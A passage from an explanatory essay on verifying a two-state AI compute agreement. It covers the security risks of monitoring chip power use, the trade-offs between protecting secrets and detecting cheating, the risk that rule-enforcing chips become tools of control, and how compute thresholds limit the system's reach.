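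The serious argument behind the slogan is that a global body would give rivals a vote on what American companies may build, and that its rules would bind honest countries more tightly than dishonest ones. But an agreement such as the one between State A and State B differs from global regulation because it has only two parties, each does its own checking, and either can leave. Someone who fears that China would ignore the rules also has a strong reason to want good verification, since without it the US would never know. Supporters still have to admit, as Harack and colleagues say plainly, that none of the verification machinery will be built unless governments want it.

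### Leaked secrets and borrowed power

Even a government that wants an agreement may fear the monitoring. A record of a chip's power use that is detailed enough, at about 1,000 readings a second, can leak data from the chip even when its security features are on. Time-stamped readings could also help an enemy locate military hardware. As of 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no civilian AI data centre thought to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state, and a verification system would give attackers a new target.

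They propose several ways to reduce the exposure. Power readings can be averaged until they no longer reveal anything about the data. The sealed facility can stand on neutral territory, with State A reading the test software before it runs. State A can lodge a hash of a sensitive fact, such as the location of a site, and reveal the fact only after an agreed delay, which could shrink as trust grows. The two states could also exempt a few sites at first. Each of these concessions protects a secret but also makes cheating easier. For example, the hashed location could be false, and State B might not find out for years.

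Even yes-or-no tests can leak secrets if State B runs enough of them. State A can refuse a question about its training code, but refusing makes it look guilty. Nobody has fully solved this problem.

The other fear is that monitoring could become control. Some proposed chips would refuse to run work that breaks the rules, so whoever sets the rules could switch off a rival's AI industry. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a device of this sort, which Ammann helped to propose. It would check compliance locally, without reporting to anyone. Its design would be public, and several parties would have to approve any change to the rules. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which State A's own machines issue the permits and State B can only watch. They also decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, which would make interviews far more useful to secret police as well as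 inspectors.

Joint approval protects State A from State B, but it does much less for a third country whose chips are subject to rules it had no part in writing, or for citizens when their government and its rival both find the same research inconvenient. The better safeguard is to keep the system's reach narrow. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to thousands of chips working for months, and calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s. If negotiators keep lowering the threshold to catch more efficient developers, inspections will eventually have to include people who use such cards to play video games.
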